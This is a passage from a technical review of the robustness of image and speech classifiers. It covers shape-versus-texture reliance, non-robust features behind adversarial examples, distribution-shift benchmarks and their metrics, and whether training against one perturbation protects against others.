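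This comparison assumes that the fine shuffle and the smoothing filter remove similar amounts of useful information. People's scores suggest that they don't, since people lost 24% of their accuracy under the fine shuffle and only 2% under smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to equalise the damage. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated J, the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them. The damage done by an alteration is

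1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

which is 0 if the categories remain as distinct as before. They compared blurring, which reduces texture, with a smooth warping of the picture, which disrupts shape. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blurring, which points back to texture.

The new alterations may partly explain the reversal. At one typical setting of each, before any matching, the five networks kept less accuracy on average under blurring (68%) than under warping (72%). Blurring also softens outlines, so some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may be a loss of shape. Their damage score also depends on which measurements they chose, and a different set might rank the alterations differently.

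Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the cue-conflict images. When 88 people tried to identify the cues, they agreed much less about the textures than about the shapes. The shape share also doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same 80% share as one that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures.

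Their alternative uses separate pictures of shapes and textures and scores each by 1/r, where r is the rank of the right answer among all the network's labels. Texture contributed 49% of ResNet-50's combined score on this test, compared with a texture share of 77% on the cue-conflict images. But Kim and colleagues chose categories with especially recognisable shapes or textures and balanced the two sets, so a result near 50% partly reflects how hard they made each set. The test also can't show which cue the network would follow when shape and texture conflict, because it shows them in separate pictures.

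Cue-conflict images show which cue determines a network's classification when shape and texture disagree, and for older convolutional networks it was usually texture. Suppression estimates how much a network needs each cue in ordinary photographs, but the results still depend on how researchers remove the cue. The evidence is clearer that the basic ResNet-50 needs both cues intact more than people do, and that training can change this.

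### Useful features that people can't see

A shortcut fails when the data changes. Some features keep working on new photographs of the same kind but fail when someone deliberately changes the pixels slightly. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) use a simple model to explain how this can happen.

Suppose that the label y is +1 or −1 and that each input consists of 10,000 independent numbers. Each number has a mean of 0.02y and a variance of 1, so it is barely related to the label, and a guess based on its sign alone is right 50.8% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, but its variance is only 1/10,000, which makes its standard deviation 0.01. For y = +1, the average is therefore centred two standard deviations above zero. It has the right sign with probability

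P(Z > −2) = 97.7%

where Z is a standard normal variable.

Now an attacker moves every number by 0.04 in the wrong direction. This is tiny compared with each number's own standard deviation of 1, but it moves the average by the full 0.04. The mean changes from 0.02y to −0.02y, and accuracy becomes

P(Z > 2) = 2.3%

If the numbers moved by 0.04 in random directions instead, the changes would almost cancel out in the average and accuracy would stay at about 97.7%. A classifier can therefore stay accurate under random noise and still fail completely under a deliberate change of the same size.

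The full model also has one strong feature, equal to y with probability 95% and to −y otherwise. A shift of 0.04 can't change its sign, so a classifier that used only this feature would be right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Adding the weak features raises ordinary accuracy to about 99%, so training that rewards only accuracy will produce a classifier that uses them too. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs is at most δ, its accuracy under the attack is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is therefore right at most 19% of the time under the attack. More data can't remove this limit, because it follows from which features predict the label.

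Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for features of this kind in real images. For a feature f, scaled to have mean 0, and a set Δ of allowed pixel changes δ, they define

useful: the average of y × f(x) is above 0

robustly useful: the average of the minimum over δ in Δ of y × f(x + δ) is also above 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. They built two types of training set to separate these features from robust ones.

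For the first, they used a network that had been adversarially trained against small pixel changes and so should rely mainly on robust features. To remake a training image x, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the network's features g matched those of x, by minimising ‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖₂. The new image xᵣ kept the label of x. Its other features came from the unrelated image, so on average they were uncorrelated with the label. Ordinary training on these images produced an accurate, somewhat robust classifier. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network's features, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. This suggests that the training data, and not just the training method, can make a classifier vulnerable.

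The other construction makes the visible content useless or misleading as a guide to the label. The researchers took a photograph, say of a dog, changed its pixels slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". A person would still see a dog with the wrong label. The researchers then trained a new network on a set of such pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

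| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered towards a random category | 63.3% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong category for each original one | 43.7% |

Random guessing would score 10%. In the last row, the visible content is misleading, because a network that learned from it would give every dog the same wrong label. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned patterns in the tiny alterations that also occur in real photographs. This also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same fragile patterns.

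Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up which found that a small part of the random version's accuracy can come from robust features that leak into the alterations. They also accept that some adversarial examples have other causes.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) separated the two cases by training four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checking whether an altered image also changed the copies' answers. If it does, the alteration probably uses a pattern in the data that all the copies learned; otherwise, it exploits a quirk of one network. Very small alterations often exploited quirks, while larger ones mostly used shared patterns. The researchers also made alterations designed to leave the copies' answers unchanged. After a random mix of mirroring, cropping, slight rotation and colour changes, the attacked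 network returned to the right answer on 86% of these images. Ordinary adversarial examples still fooled the network 95% of the time after the same changes.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated the robust-features experiment with a stronger attack, which could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Under this attack, an adversarially trained network was still 61.6% accurate, but a network trained normally on the "robust" images was only 2.0% accurate. They found that those images still contained non-robust features, so the original procedure had not fully separated robust features from non-robust ones.

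In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether non-robust features are real properties of objects. They made pictures that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and used them to train networks in several ways. On a set of small photographs, networks trained on non-robust pictures reached 65% of normal accuracy when trained with labels but only 7% with contrastive learning, which uses no labels. Networks trained on robust pictures reached 88% and 78%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts for one type of training than generally useful information. Both sets of pictures came from networks trained with labels, so their origin alone can't explain why only the robust features carried over to contrastive learning.

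### Errors without dataset bias

Training photographs contain many accidental regularities, such as cows on grass and objects in their usual pose. If these were the only cause of brittleness, a network trained on data without them should be reliable. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, using computer-generated pictures.

They took 40 three-dimensional models from each of 11 object categories and rendered every model 1,000 times. For each picture, a program randomly chose the camera's position, direction, tilt and field of view, and the number, position, size and colour of the lights. Every object had the same plain material and every picture the same background. Background, texture and viewpoint therefore gave no clue to the category. The test pictures came from the same random process, so there was no distribution shift.

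The search for errors began with the camera settings of a correctly classified picture. An evolutionary algorithm rendered pictures at nearby settings, moved towards those on which the network did worse, and repeated this until the network made a mistake. It needed only the network's output and stayed within the range of settings used in training. For a ResNet-18, it found an error near 71% of the correctly classified pictures, after an average change of 1.83% of the camera's range. Changing only the lights produced an error in 42% of cases. For a vision transformer, changing the camera settings produced an error in 85% of cases.

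Aliasing can't be the whole explanation, because networks with Zhang's blur still failed in 45% of cases, and those with Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive sampling failed in 53%. The errors also didn't cluster at unusual viewpoints or in upside-down pictures, the views people find hardest.

Madan and colleagues favour an explanation based on the boundaries between categories. An image can change in so many directions that a small change often moves it across a boundary, and no realistic training set covers the whole boundary. If the network places the boundary slightly wrong, many images it classifies correctly will be close to ones it misclassifies.

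They first tested this on lists of random numbers. Every number was between −10 and 10 in one category and between 20 and 40 in the other, so the task was trivial. Networks classified more than 99% of new lists correctly, but unless the training set was very large, the search found an error near almost every list. Networks needed almost 100 times as much training data to become robust on lists of 100 numbers as on lists of 20, and for lists of 500 even 10 million examples were not enough. Plots of the networks' answers showed the errors in a continuous region next to the boundary, as the explanation predicts.

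The evidence from the rendered objects is weaker. The networks classified only 58% to 82% of ordinary test pictures correctly. A network that gets a quarter of random views wrong will have errors near many of the views it gets right, so finding them is less surprising than for a nearly perfect classifier. The researchers also couldn't draw the same plots for objects, because nobody can say exactly where one category of pictures ends and another begins.

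The results still count against blaming dataset bias alone, because the networks made these errors with no biased background, texture or viewpoint to rely on. But the results don't rule out non-robust features as a cause. The model by Tsipras and colleagues also has no dataset bias, and its training and test data come from the same distribution, yet a small deliberate change makes it fail.

### What rotation and accent failures can establish

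When a small rotation changes a network's answer, the answer must depend on something that the rotation altered. But a rotation alters many things at once, including the direction of outlines, the grain of fur or wood, and the value of almost every pixel. The rotation tests can't settle the texture dispute, because a network could fail whether it had learned only upright shapes or only upright textures. Singhal and colleagues showed that orientation caused most of the loss in their test, but not which feature responded to it.

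Non-robust features, which small pixel changes can disrupt, are probably not the main reason classifiers misclassify rotated images. Adversarial training against small pixel changes discourages classifiers from relying on these features, but in tests by Engstrom and colleagues it gave almost no protection against rotation.

A failure also doesn't prove that the network lacks the information it needs. In the text experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues, both training methods trained only a final linear layer on features from the same fixed language model, so each review had identical features under both methods. With the misleading marker, accuracy was 11.7% after ordinary training and 67.2% after the other method, which means ordinary training had given too little weight to useful information in the features. Jiang and colleagues cite work that found shape information in the middle layers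 of networks whose answers followed texture. In OR-Bench, linear probes recovered more about an object's rotation than the models' answers did. In such cases, retraining the last step may help more than learning new features.

Accent failures may not involve a shortcut. A recogniser has to use the frequencies of the vowel to tell "pen" from "pin", as a person does. If it was trained on few speakers with a particular accent, it can use the right feature and still put the boundary between the two words in the wrong place. The matched phrases in the study by Koenecke and colleagues show that the sound of the speech caused errors, but not whether the recognisers misplaced a boundary or relied on a misleading cue.

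To show that a feature causes errors, researchers have to change it and little else, then check whether the errors change as predicted. When Parekh damped the accent directions in ACES, the gap between accents didn't shrink, so a feature that reveals an accent doesn't necessarily cause the errors.

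## What do distribution-shift benchmarks measure?

A distribution-shift benchmark measures a model's accuracy on one dataset that differs from its training data. The score depends on the model's robustness, but also on how the testers made or chose the new data and how accurate the model is on ordinary data. The table shows what the main test sets change and what they keep. The first five are for classifiers trained on ImageNet.

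| Test set | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather or digital effects | The photographs and their labels |
| ImageNetV2 | The photographs | The source and the collection procedure |
| ObjectNet | Background, rotation and viewpoint | 113 of the categories |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other artworks replace photographs | 200 of the categories |
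| ImageNet-A | Only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 200 of the categories |
| WILDS | The hospital, camera, region, year or user | The task |
| Aurora (speech) | Background noise | The speakers and their words |

### Altered copies

Some of the corruptions in ImageNet-C are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare a network's errors with those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the network's error rate under corruption c at strength s, and A(s, c) is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

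CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ A(s, c)

where the sums run over the five strengths. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions. It is 100% for AlexNet by definition and 76.7% for ResNet-50. The average hides large differences, since ResNet-50's corruption error is 57% for brightness changes and 89% for glass blur.

A network can do well on this measure just by making fewer errors on photographs of every kind. A second measure therefore counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

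relative CE(c) = Σₛ (E(s, c) − E₀) / Σₛ (A(s, c) − A₀)

E₀ and A₀ are the error rates on unaltered photographs, which are 23.9% for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet. Suppose a corruption raises them to 60% and 80% at every strength. ResNet-50's corruption error is then 60/80, or 75%, but its relative corruption error is 36.1/36.5, or 99%. Hendrycks and Dietterich similarly found almost no improvement in relative corruption error from AlexNet to the ResNets, although the ResNets made far fewer errors on corrupted photographs.

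*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) uses 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr to check whether simulated blur resembles real blur. Networks ranked in a similar order on both, but the gains differed in size. In *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), adding a second form of data augmentation lowered a network's error from 55% to 45% on simulated blur, but only from 54.2% to 51.7% on real blur.

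Speech researchers have long used altered copies too. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention several popular sets of noisy recordings, including Aurora (Hirsch and Pearce, 2000), which adds recorded noise at fixed levels, such as street or train sounds, to spoken strings of digits. Since the speakers and words stay the same, any rise in word error rate (WER) comes from the noise. Aurora can't show how accurately a recogniser transcribes a new accent, because that requires recordings of other speakers.

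### New photographs

Benjamin Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took photographs from Flickr, as ImageNet's makers had done, and paid online workers to pick the ones that showed a given category. The share of workers who picked a photograph is its selection frequency, which averaged 0.71 for original ImageNet photographs in the same task. The researchers made three test sets of 10,000 photographs each from one pool of candidates and removed the wrong labels they found.

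| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequency in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Choosing different correctly labelled photographs changed accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and similar ones. The large drop usually quoted for ImageNetV2 comes from the first set. Its selection frequencies were close to those of the original ImageNet test set, but accuracy still fell, so selection frequency doesn't capture everything that makes a photograph hard to classify.

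ImageNet mostly shows objects in their usual pose and place. For *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), workers photographed objects in their own homes, following random instructions for the object's rotation, its location and the camera's viewpoint. The set has 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On these shared categories, models' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. The licence forbids training on ObjectNet, and every picture has a thin red border that helps developers find copies in their training data.

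Another cause of this drop is that many of the pictures show several objects but have only one label, as Borji (2020) pointed out in *ObjectNet Dataset*. Cropping the pictures to the labelled object raised accuracy by 20 to 30 percentage points. For bananas, one model's accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. However, Borji's accuracies on whole pictures were lower than the original study's, so cropping recovered only about 10 to 15 points of the original drop. Cropping also removed most of the background, which ObjectNet varies on purpose, so not all of the recovery comes from removing other objects.

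Borji also found wrong labels and objects that people could hardly recognise. If 5% of a test set's labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores about 95%, and the missing 5 points look like brittleness. These problems don't explain the whole drop in accuracy on ObjectNet. Borji estimated that, even with a generous allowance for cropping, a gap of at least 15 points would remain.

ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. ImageNet's makers told workers to leave out drawings and paintings, so such images are unfamiliar to a classifier trained only on ImageNet. They may be familiar to a model trained on pictures from Instagram, where artworks are common. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* points out that nobody can tell whether ImageNet-R is a distribution shift for such a model without examining its training data.

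### Photographs that one network got wrong

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built ImageNet-A by downloading photographs from several websites and discarding every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly or for which it gave the right category a probability above 15%. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed this filter. The finished set has 7,500 photographs, according to *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019).

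A ResNet-50 does badly on ImageNet-A by design, so its score can't be compared fairly with those of other networks. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the score expected from guessing. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. Photographs that one network misclassifies are also hard for weaker networks, but not necessarily for better ones.

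The same thing happened with Swag, a text-based test of common sense that also excluded questions existing models could answer. The best model scored 59% when the test appeared, compared with 85% for a human expert. Two months later, the language model BERT scored 86%.

### Hospitals, cameras and regions

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets from practical uses of machine learning, such as finding tumours in tissue, identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras, and detecting abusive comments. Each example belongs to a domain d, such as one hospital or one camera. If P_d is the distribution of data in domain d, the training and test data are two mixtures of the same form:

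P_train = Σ_d q_d P_d and P_test = Σ_d r_d P_d

where the weights q_d and r_d are each domain's share of the data.

In domain generalisation, the test domains don't appear in the training data. For example, the tumour detector is trained on slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another, where staff may stain and scan tissue differently. In a subpopulation shift, the test domains all appear in the training data, but in different proportions, and the score is usually the accuracy on the worst domain. One dataset combines the two by testing how well models classify land use in satellite images from later years and scoring them on their worst region. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a model classifies 55.3% of images from the Americas correctly but only 32.8% of those from Africa, so its score is 32.8%.

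WILDS, a benchmark by Koh and colleagues, includes only shifts that clearly lowered accuracy. It leaves out shifts that didn't, such as new locations for a driving system that recognises objects and new users for a program that classifies reviews. WILDS can therefore test whether a method helps with harmful shifts, but it can't measure how often a real change of hospital, camera or user lowers accuracy.

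### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues use two imaginary models to show why raw accuracy on shifted data misleads. Model A falls from 80% on standard data to 75% on shifted data, while model B falls from 90% to 76%. Model B is still more accurate on the shifted data, but its lead has shrunk from 10 points to 1. A model's expected drop depends on its accuracy on standard data, so comparing the drops is not enough either.

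They therefore estimate a baseline β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is its standard accuracy and acc₂ its shifted accuracy. To find β, they convert accuracies p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fit a straight line through the results of standard models.

Suppose a shift lowers an ordinary model's log-odds by 0.5. Model A's standard accuracy of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.89, or an expected accuracy of 70.8%. Model A scored 75%, so its effective robustness is +4.2 points. Model B's log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.70, or an expected accuracy of 84.5%. It scored 76%, so its effective robustness is −8.5 points.

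A high value doesn't make a model useful, since a change in training could raise effective robustness while lowering both accuracies. Relative robustness checks for this by comparing the changed model f′ directly with the original f:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

If model A were model B after special training, its relative robustness would be 75 − 76 = −1 point. The training would have reduced the drop in accuracy but slightly increased the number of errors on the shifted data. A useful method has to raise both measures.

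Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. They describe 78 standard models, 86 that used a method meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on much more data, but the paper doesn't account for the other ten. The natural shifts were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four tests based on video frames. The synthetic shifts included 38 corruptions, pictures redrawn in other styles, and adversarial pixel changes. When a test covered only some of ImageNet's categories, they computed standard accuracy on the same ones. Their main finding, based on effective robustness rather than raw accuracy, was that robustness to synthetic shifts rarely carried over to natural ones.

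Small values of effective robustness are weak evidence of real robustness. On ImageNetV2, standard models with no special training ranged from at least 0.9 points below the baseline to 1.0 above it. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the highest value that Taori and colleagues highlight was 2.1 points. With 10,000 photographs, chance can also move a measured accuracy by up to about one point.

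### Accuracy on the line

The baseline is useful because standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy very well on many test sets. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues found

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. Each extra point on the old test set therefore brought about 1.1 points on the new one. If developers had gradually tuned their models to the old photographs, later models should have gained less on the new ones. This result counts against that explanation for the drop. The formula can't hold all the way up, however, because it gives a perfect classifier only 90.8% on the new photographs. Log-odds avoid this problem, as does the similar probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p by Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable.

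Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a straight line could arise. Each image has a difficulty t, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A classifier with skill s labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − t). Averaging over all images gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, this is a linear function of s for any test set, so plotting the accuracies on two test sets against each other also gives a straight line.

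For example, if σ = 1 and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5, the accuracy of a classifier with a skill of 1 falls from 76% to 64%, while that of a classifier with a skill of 2 falls from 92% to 86%. The better classifier loses half as many points, but both fall by the same amount on the probit scale, so neither is more robust. The model assumes that the same images are hard for all classifiers. Recht and colleagues present it as an illustration, not as the true cause.

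*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looks for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models, from modern networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line on the probit scale explains.

| Training data | Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Repeated collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
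| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs, after ImageNet training | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Animal photographs only | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Training for longer, using more data of the same kind or changing a model's size mostly moved the model along the line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift, not above it. A developer who raises standard accuracy can therefore expect higher accuracy under these shifts too, but the gap between the two remains.

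### Where the line breaks

For the tumour detectors in WILDS, the linear relationship between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at a new hospital nearly disappears. Models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. The variation persisted when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model, so chance differences between runs don't fully explain it. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation, but pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the link between the two accuracies. A developer who chose a tumour detector by its accuracy at the training hospitals could easily get one that fails at a new hospital.

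The link was also weaker for some corruptions of CIFAR-10, especially random pixel noise. The simple model of difficulty suggests that this may happen when noise disrupts features that only some networks rely on. Which images are hard then depends on the network, so a single skill value can't describe each network.

The relation between standard and shifted accuracy can even reverse when a shortcut is useful in the standard data and misleading in the shifted data. In the text experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues, ordinary training always gave higher accuracy on held-out data than invariant risk minimisation, but lower accuracy once the shortcut pointed to the wrong label. The model with the best standard score was therefore the worst one for the shifted data. Shortcuts probably seldom reverse so completely.

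A high R² can also be misleading. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, trained models to predict from census data whether people in different US states earned more than $50,000. When they first turned the data into text embeddings, many models gave everyone the same answer. Such a model's accuracy in each state is the share of people there for whom that answer is right, so all the models that give the same answer land on one point in the plot. A cluster at that point and a cluster of working models elsewhere can produce a good straight-line fit, even if accuracy in one state is a poor predictor of accuracy in another among the working models.

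### Increasing a shift gradually

Most test sets of real photographs contain a shift at only one strength. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to vary 14 shifts continuously. Eight were shifts in style, such as cartoons and paintings, and six were in weather, such as snow and fog. For each shift and each of 100 ImageNet categories, they trained an adapter for the generator, like those Bagat and colleagues trained for accents. Multiplying the adapter's correction by a larger strength s makes the snow heavier or the cartoon style stronger. Applying the adapter only in the last 75% of the generation steps keeps the picture's layout roughly the same. A filter removed most pictures that no longer showed the right category, leaving 192,168 pictures at six values of s from 0 to 2.5.

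This design lets researchers find a classifier's failure point for each picture, the lowest s at which its answer is wrong. In snow, failures increased gradually. In the cartoon style, many occurred near a strength of 1.5, perhaps because the pictures begin to resemble ImageNet's "comic book" category. Rankings also changed with strength. Under the painting style, a basic vision transformer did better than the other architectures at low strength but worse at high strength. A single average would hide this difference from a developer who expects only mild changes.

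Among more than 40 classifiers, larger models tended to lose less accuracy under distribution shift. To test whether size itself helped, Dünkel and colleagues computed the partial correlation between size and accuracy under shift, controlling for standard accuracy. For DeiT3, a family of vision transformers, the partial correlation was −0.358. They conclude that the larger models' gains come from their higher standard accuracy rather than their size.

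This conclusion depends on what counts as standard accuracy. On generated pictures without any shift, all five DeiT3 models scored 91% or 92%. Under the strongest shift, their accuracy rose steadily with size, from 77% for the smallest to 81% for the largest. The larger models therefore did lose less than their accuracy on the unshifted pictures would predict, but five models are too few to settle the question. The generator may also change other things along with the weather or style, so the intended shift may not cause every failure.

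### The choice of comparison models

Effective robustness measures a model against other models, so it can change when the comparison group does. On the animal photographs in WILDS, for example, models first trained on ImageNet follow a different line from models trained only on those photographs. A typical ImageNet-pretrained model can therefore seem unusually robust or fragile when compared with the second group, even though it is ordinary within its own.

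Effective robustness is harder to interpret for models trained on huge web collections. Taori and colleagues fitted their baseline to models trained only on ImageNet's standard 1,000 categories. A model trained on other data may lie above that line because its features are more robust, or because its training data included pictures like those in the shifted test. Effective robustness doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show whether the model is accurate enough to use, since a model can lie well above the line and still be wrong half the time.

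### Averages that hide a group

An average can improve while results for a small group get much worse. Suppose accented speech makes up 5% of the words in a test set, and a recogniser has a word error rate (WER) of 30% on it and 5% on the rest. Its overall WER is 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 5, or 6.25%. If a new version has a WER of 45% on accented speech and 4% on the rest, its overall WER falls to 6.05%, even though it makes 50% more errors on accented speech.

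Reporting accuracy on the worst group, as WILDS does for subpopulation shifts, would reveal this problem. But the testers have to know each example's group, and they need enough examples from every group. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate for each of 16 groups and the test includes 100 examples per group. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 4 points, and the lowest of the 16 will typically be about 73%, even though the classifier is equally accurate for every group. A fresh sample from the lowest-scoring group would show whether its low score was due to chance.

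## Does training against one kind of change protect against others?

Training against one kind of change sometimes protects against others, mainly when both changes disturb the same features of the input. Image classifiers trained on noisy pictures also do better on pixelated ones, but worse on foggy ones. Training against small pixel changes gives little protection against rotations, and methods that help with altered pictures usually don't help with new photographs.

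| Training | Test | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Other corruptions of fine detail | Often a large gain |
| Random noise | Fog and low contrast | Large loss |
| Many varied edits | Corruptions not used in training | Gain on most |
| Small pixel changes | Rotations and shifts | Little change |
| Rotations | Small pixel changes | No gain |
| Corruptions or small pixel changes | New photographs of the same kinds of object | Little or no gain |
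| Varied edits or small pixel changes | Paintings and other artworks | Gain in several cases |

In speech, adapters trained on some accents also reduced errors on most of the accents that Bagat and colleagues left out of training.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing the same network trained with and without a method. Many studies instead check whether finished models that are robust to one change are also robust to another. Such a correlation can have other causes, such as some models having more training data. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to brightness changes or Gaussian blur predicted robustness to new photographs better than many other synthetic tests did. But models trained on brightened or blurred pictures had no substantial effective robustness on new photographs, so the correlation was a poor guide to the effect of training.

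### Noise, blur and fog

A picture can be split into patterns of different frequencies. High frequencies are fine detail, such as brightness that alternates from pixel to pixel, and low frequencies are gradual changes across large areas. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Random noise has a greater share of high frequencies than photographs do, while fog and reduced contrast mainly alter low frequencies.

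Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used these differences to explain which gains carry over. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested them on 15 corruptions at five strengths. The table gives average accuracy on some of these corruptions. For the last column, they trained a separate network for each row, using every corruption except the one in that row.

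| Test | Ordinary training | Random noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment | Other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% | 93.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% | 85.0% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% | 90.2% |

Training on random noise raised accuracy by 24 points on glass blur but lowered it by 18 points in fog and 25 points under low contrast. Adversarial training against small pixel changes had similar effects, though accuracy fell less under low contrast. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 96.3% to 87.3%.

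Noise hides fine detail, so a network trained with it learns to rely on low frequencies, which fog and low contrast disturb. Yin and colleagues tested this explanation by adding wave patterns of one frequency at a time to images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The networks trained with noise or adversarial examples were much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. When the added noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the other two.

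Fine detail can help an ordinary network classify images. Networks trained and tested on ImageNet pictures containing only very high frequencies were more than 50% accurate, although people could see almost nothing in the pictures.

Frequency doesn't explain everything, however. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog, but accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Yin's team suggests that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the picture. The noise also has a different pattern from real fog, so learning to cope with one may not help with the other.

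Training on other corruptions gave better results, raising accuracy on 12 of the 13 corruptions that the researchers could test this way and lowering it slightly on brightness changes. But many of the test corruptions closely resembled one in the training set. For example, the network tested on shot noise had trained on speckle noise, and the one tested on Gaussian blur had trained on defocus blur. Fog closely resembled fewer of the training corruptions, and accuracy on it rose by only 0.6 points. This suggests that similarity between the training and test corruptions matters, although fog also left less room for improvement because the ordinary network was already 90% accurate on it.

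AutoAugment is a varied mixture of image edits that an automatic search selected to raise accuracy on ordinary pictures. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast edits because the test included those changes. It still raised average accuracy over the 15 corruptions from 77.3% to 86.1%, compared with 82.9% for training with noise and 81.0% for adversarial training. It did worse than ordinary training only on pixelation. On 12 ImageNet corruptions, it raised average accuracy from 50.9% to 58.8%.

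Varied edits therefore seem to protect more widely than a single kind of noise, but AutoAugment also made the network more sensitive to some frequencies. Yin and colleagues warn that developers who keep choosing the training edits that score best on a benchmark can fit those edits to its supposedly unseen corruptions.

### Small pixel changes and rotations

Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained against small pixel changes are still easy to mislead with rotations. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested whether training against each kind of change protects against the other, then trained networks against both at once. At each training step, they searched for the worst pixel change and the worst rotation and shift for each picture, and trained on whichever gave the higher loss. The table gives worst-case accuracy. In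 the columns marked "either", the attacker can use whichever kind of change works on each picture.

| Training | MNIST, pixel changes | MNIST, rotations and shifts | MNIST, either | CIFAR-10, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pixel changes | 91.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 8.7% |
| Rotations and shifts | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Worse of the two | 89.6% | 85.6% | 83.8% | 65.7% |

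Neither training against pixel changes nor training against rotations and shifts gave useful protection against the other kind of change. On CIFAR-10, training against pixel changes raised accuracy under rotations and shifts from 5.9% to only about 9%.

Training against both changes worked fairly well, but the combined networks' scores against either change fell 8 points short of the best possible on MNIST and 5 points short on CIFAR-10. Those best possible scores, 91.4% and 71.0%, assume that one network could match each specialised network on its own task.

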